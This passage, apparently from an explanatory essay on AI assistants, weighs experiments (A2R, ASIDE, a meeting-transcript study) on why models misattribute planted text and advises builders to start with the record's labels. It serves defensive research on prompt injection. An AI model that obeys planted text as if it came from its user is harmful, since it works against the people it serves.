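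The best evidence about the cause comes from experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. A2R received the same input before and after training, so its original failures can't all be due to missing information. *ASIDE* changed only the mark on the planted text, so weak marks must account for some of the errors. In the meeting study, better voice samples reduced the errors before any language model interpreted the transcript. Each view is supported by at least one successful remedy that the other two don't easily explain, and these remedies come from different settings. For anyone building an assistant, this suggests starting with the record, because a model that relies more on its labels also depends more on the accuracy of the software that writes them.
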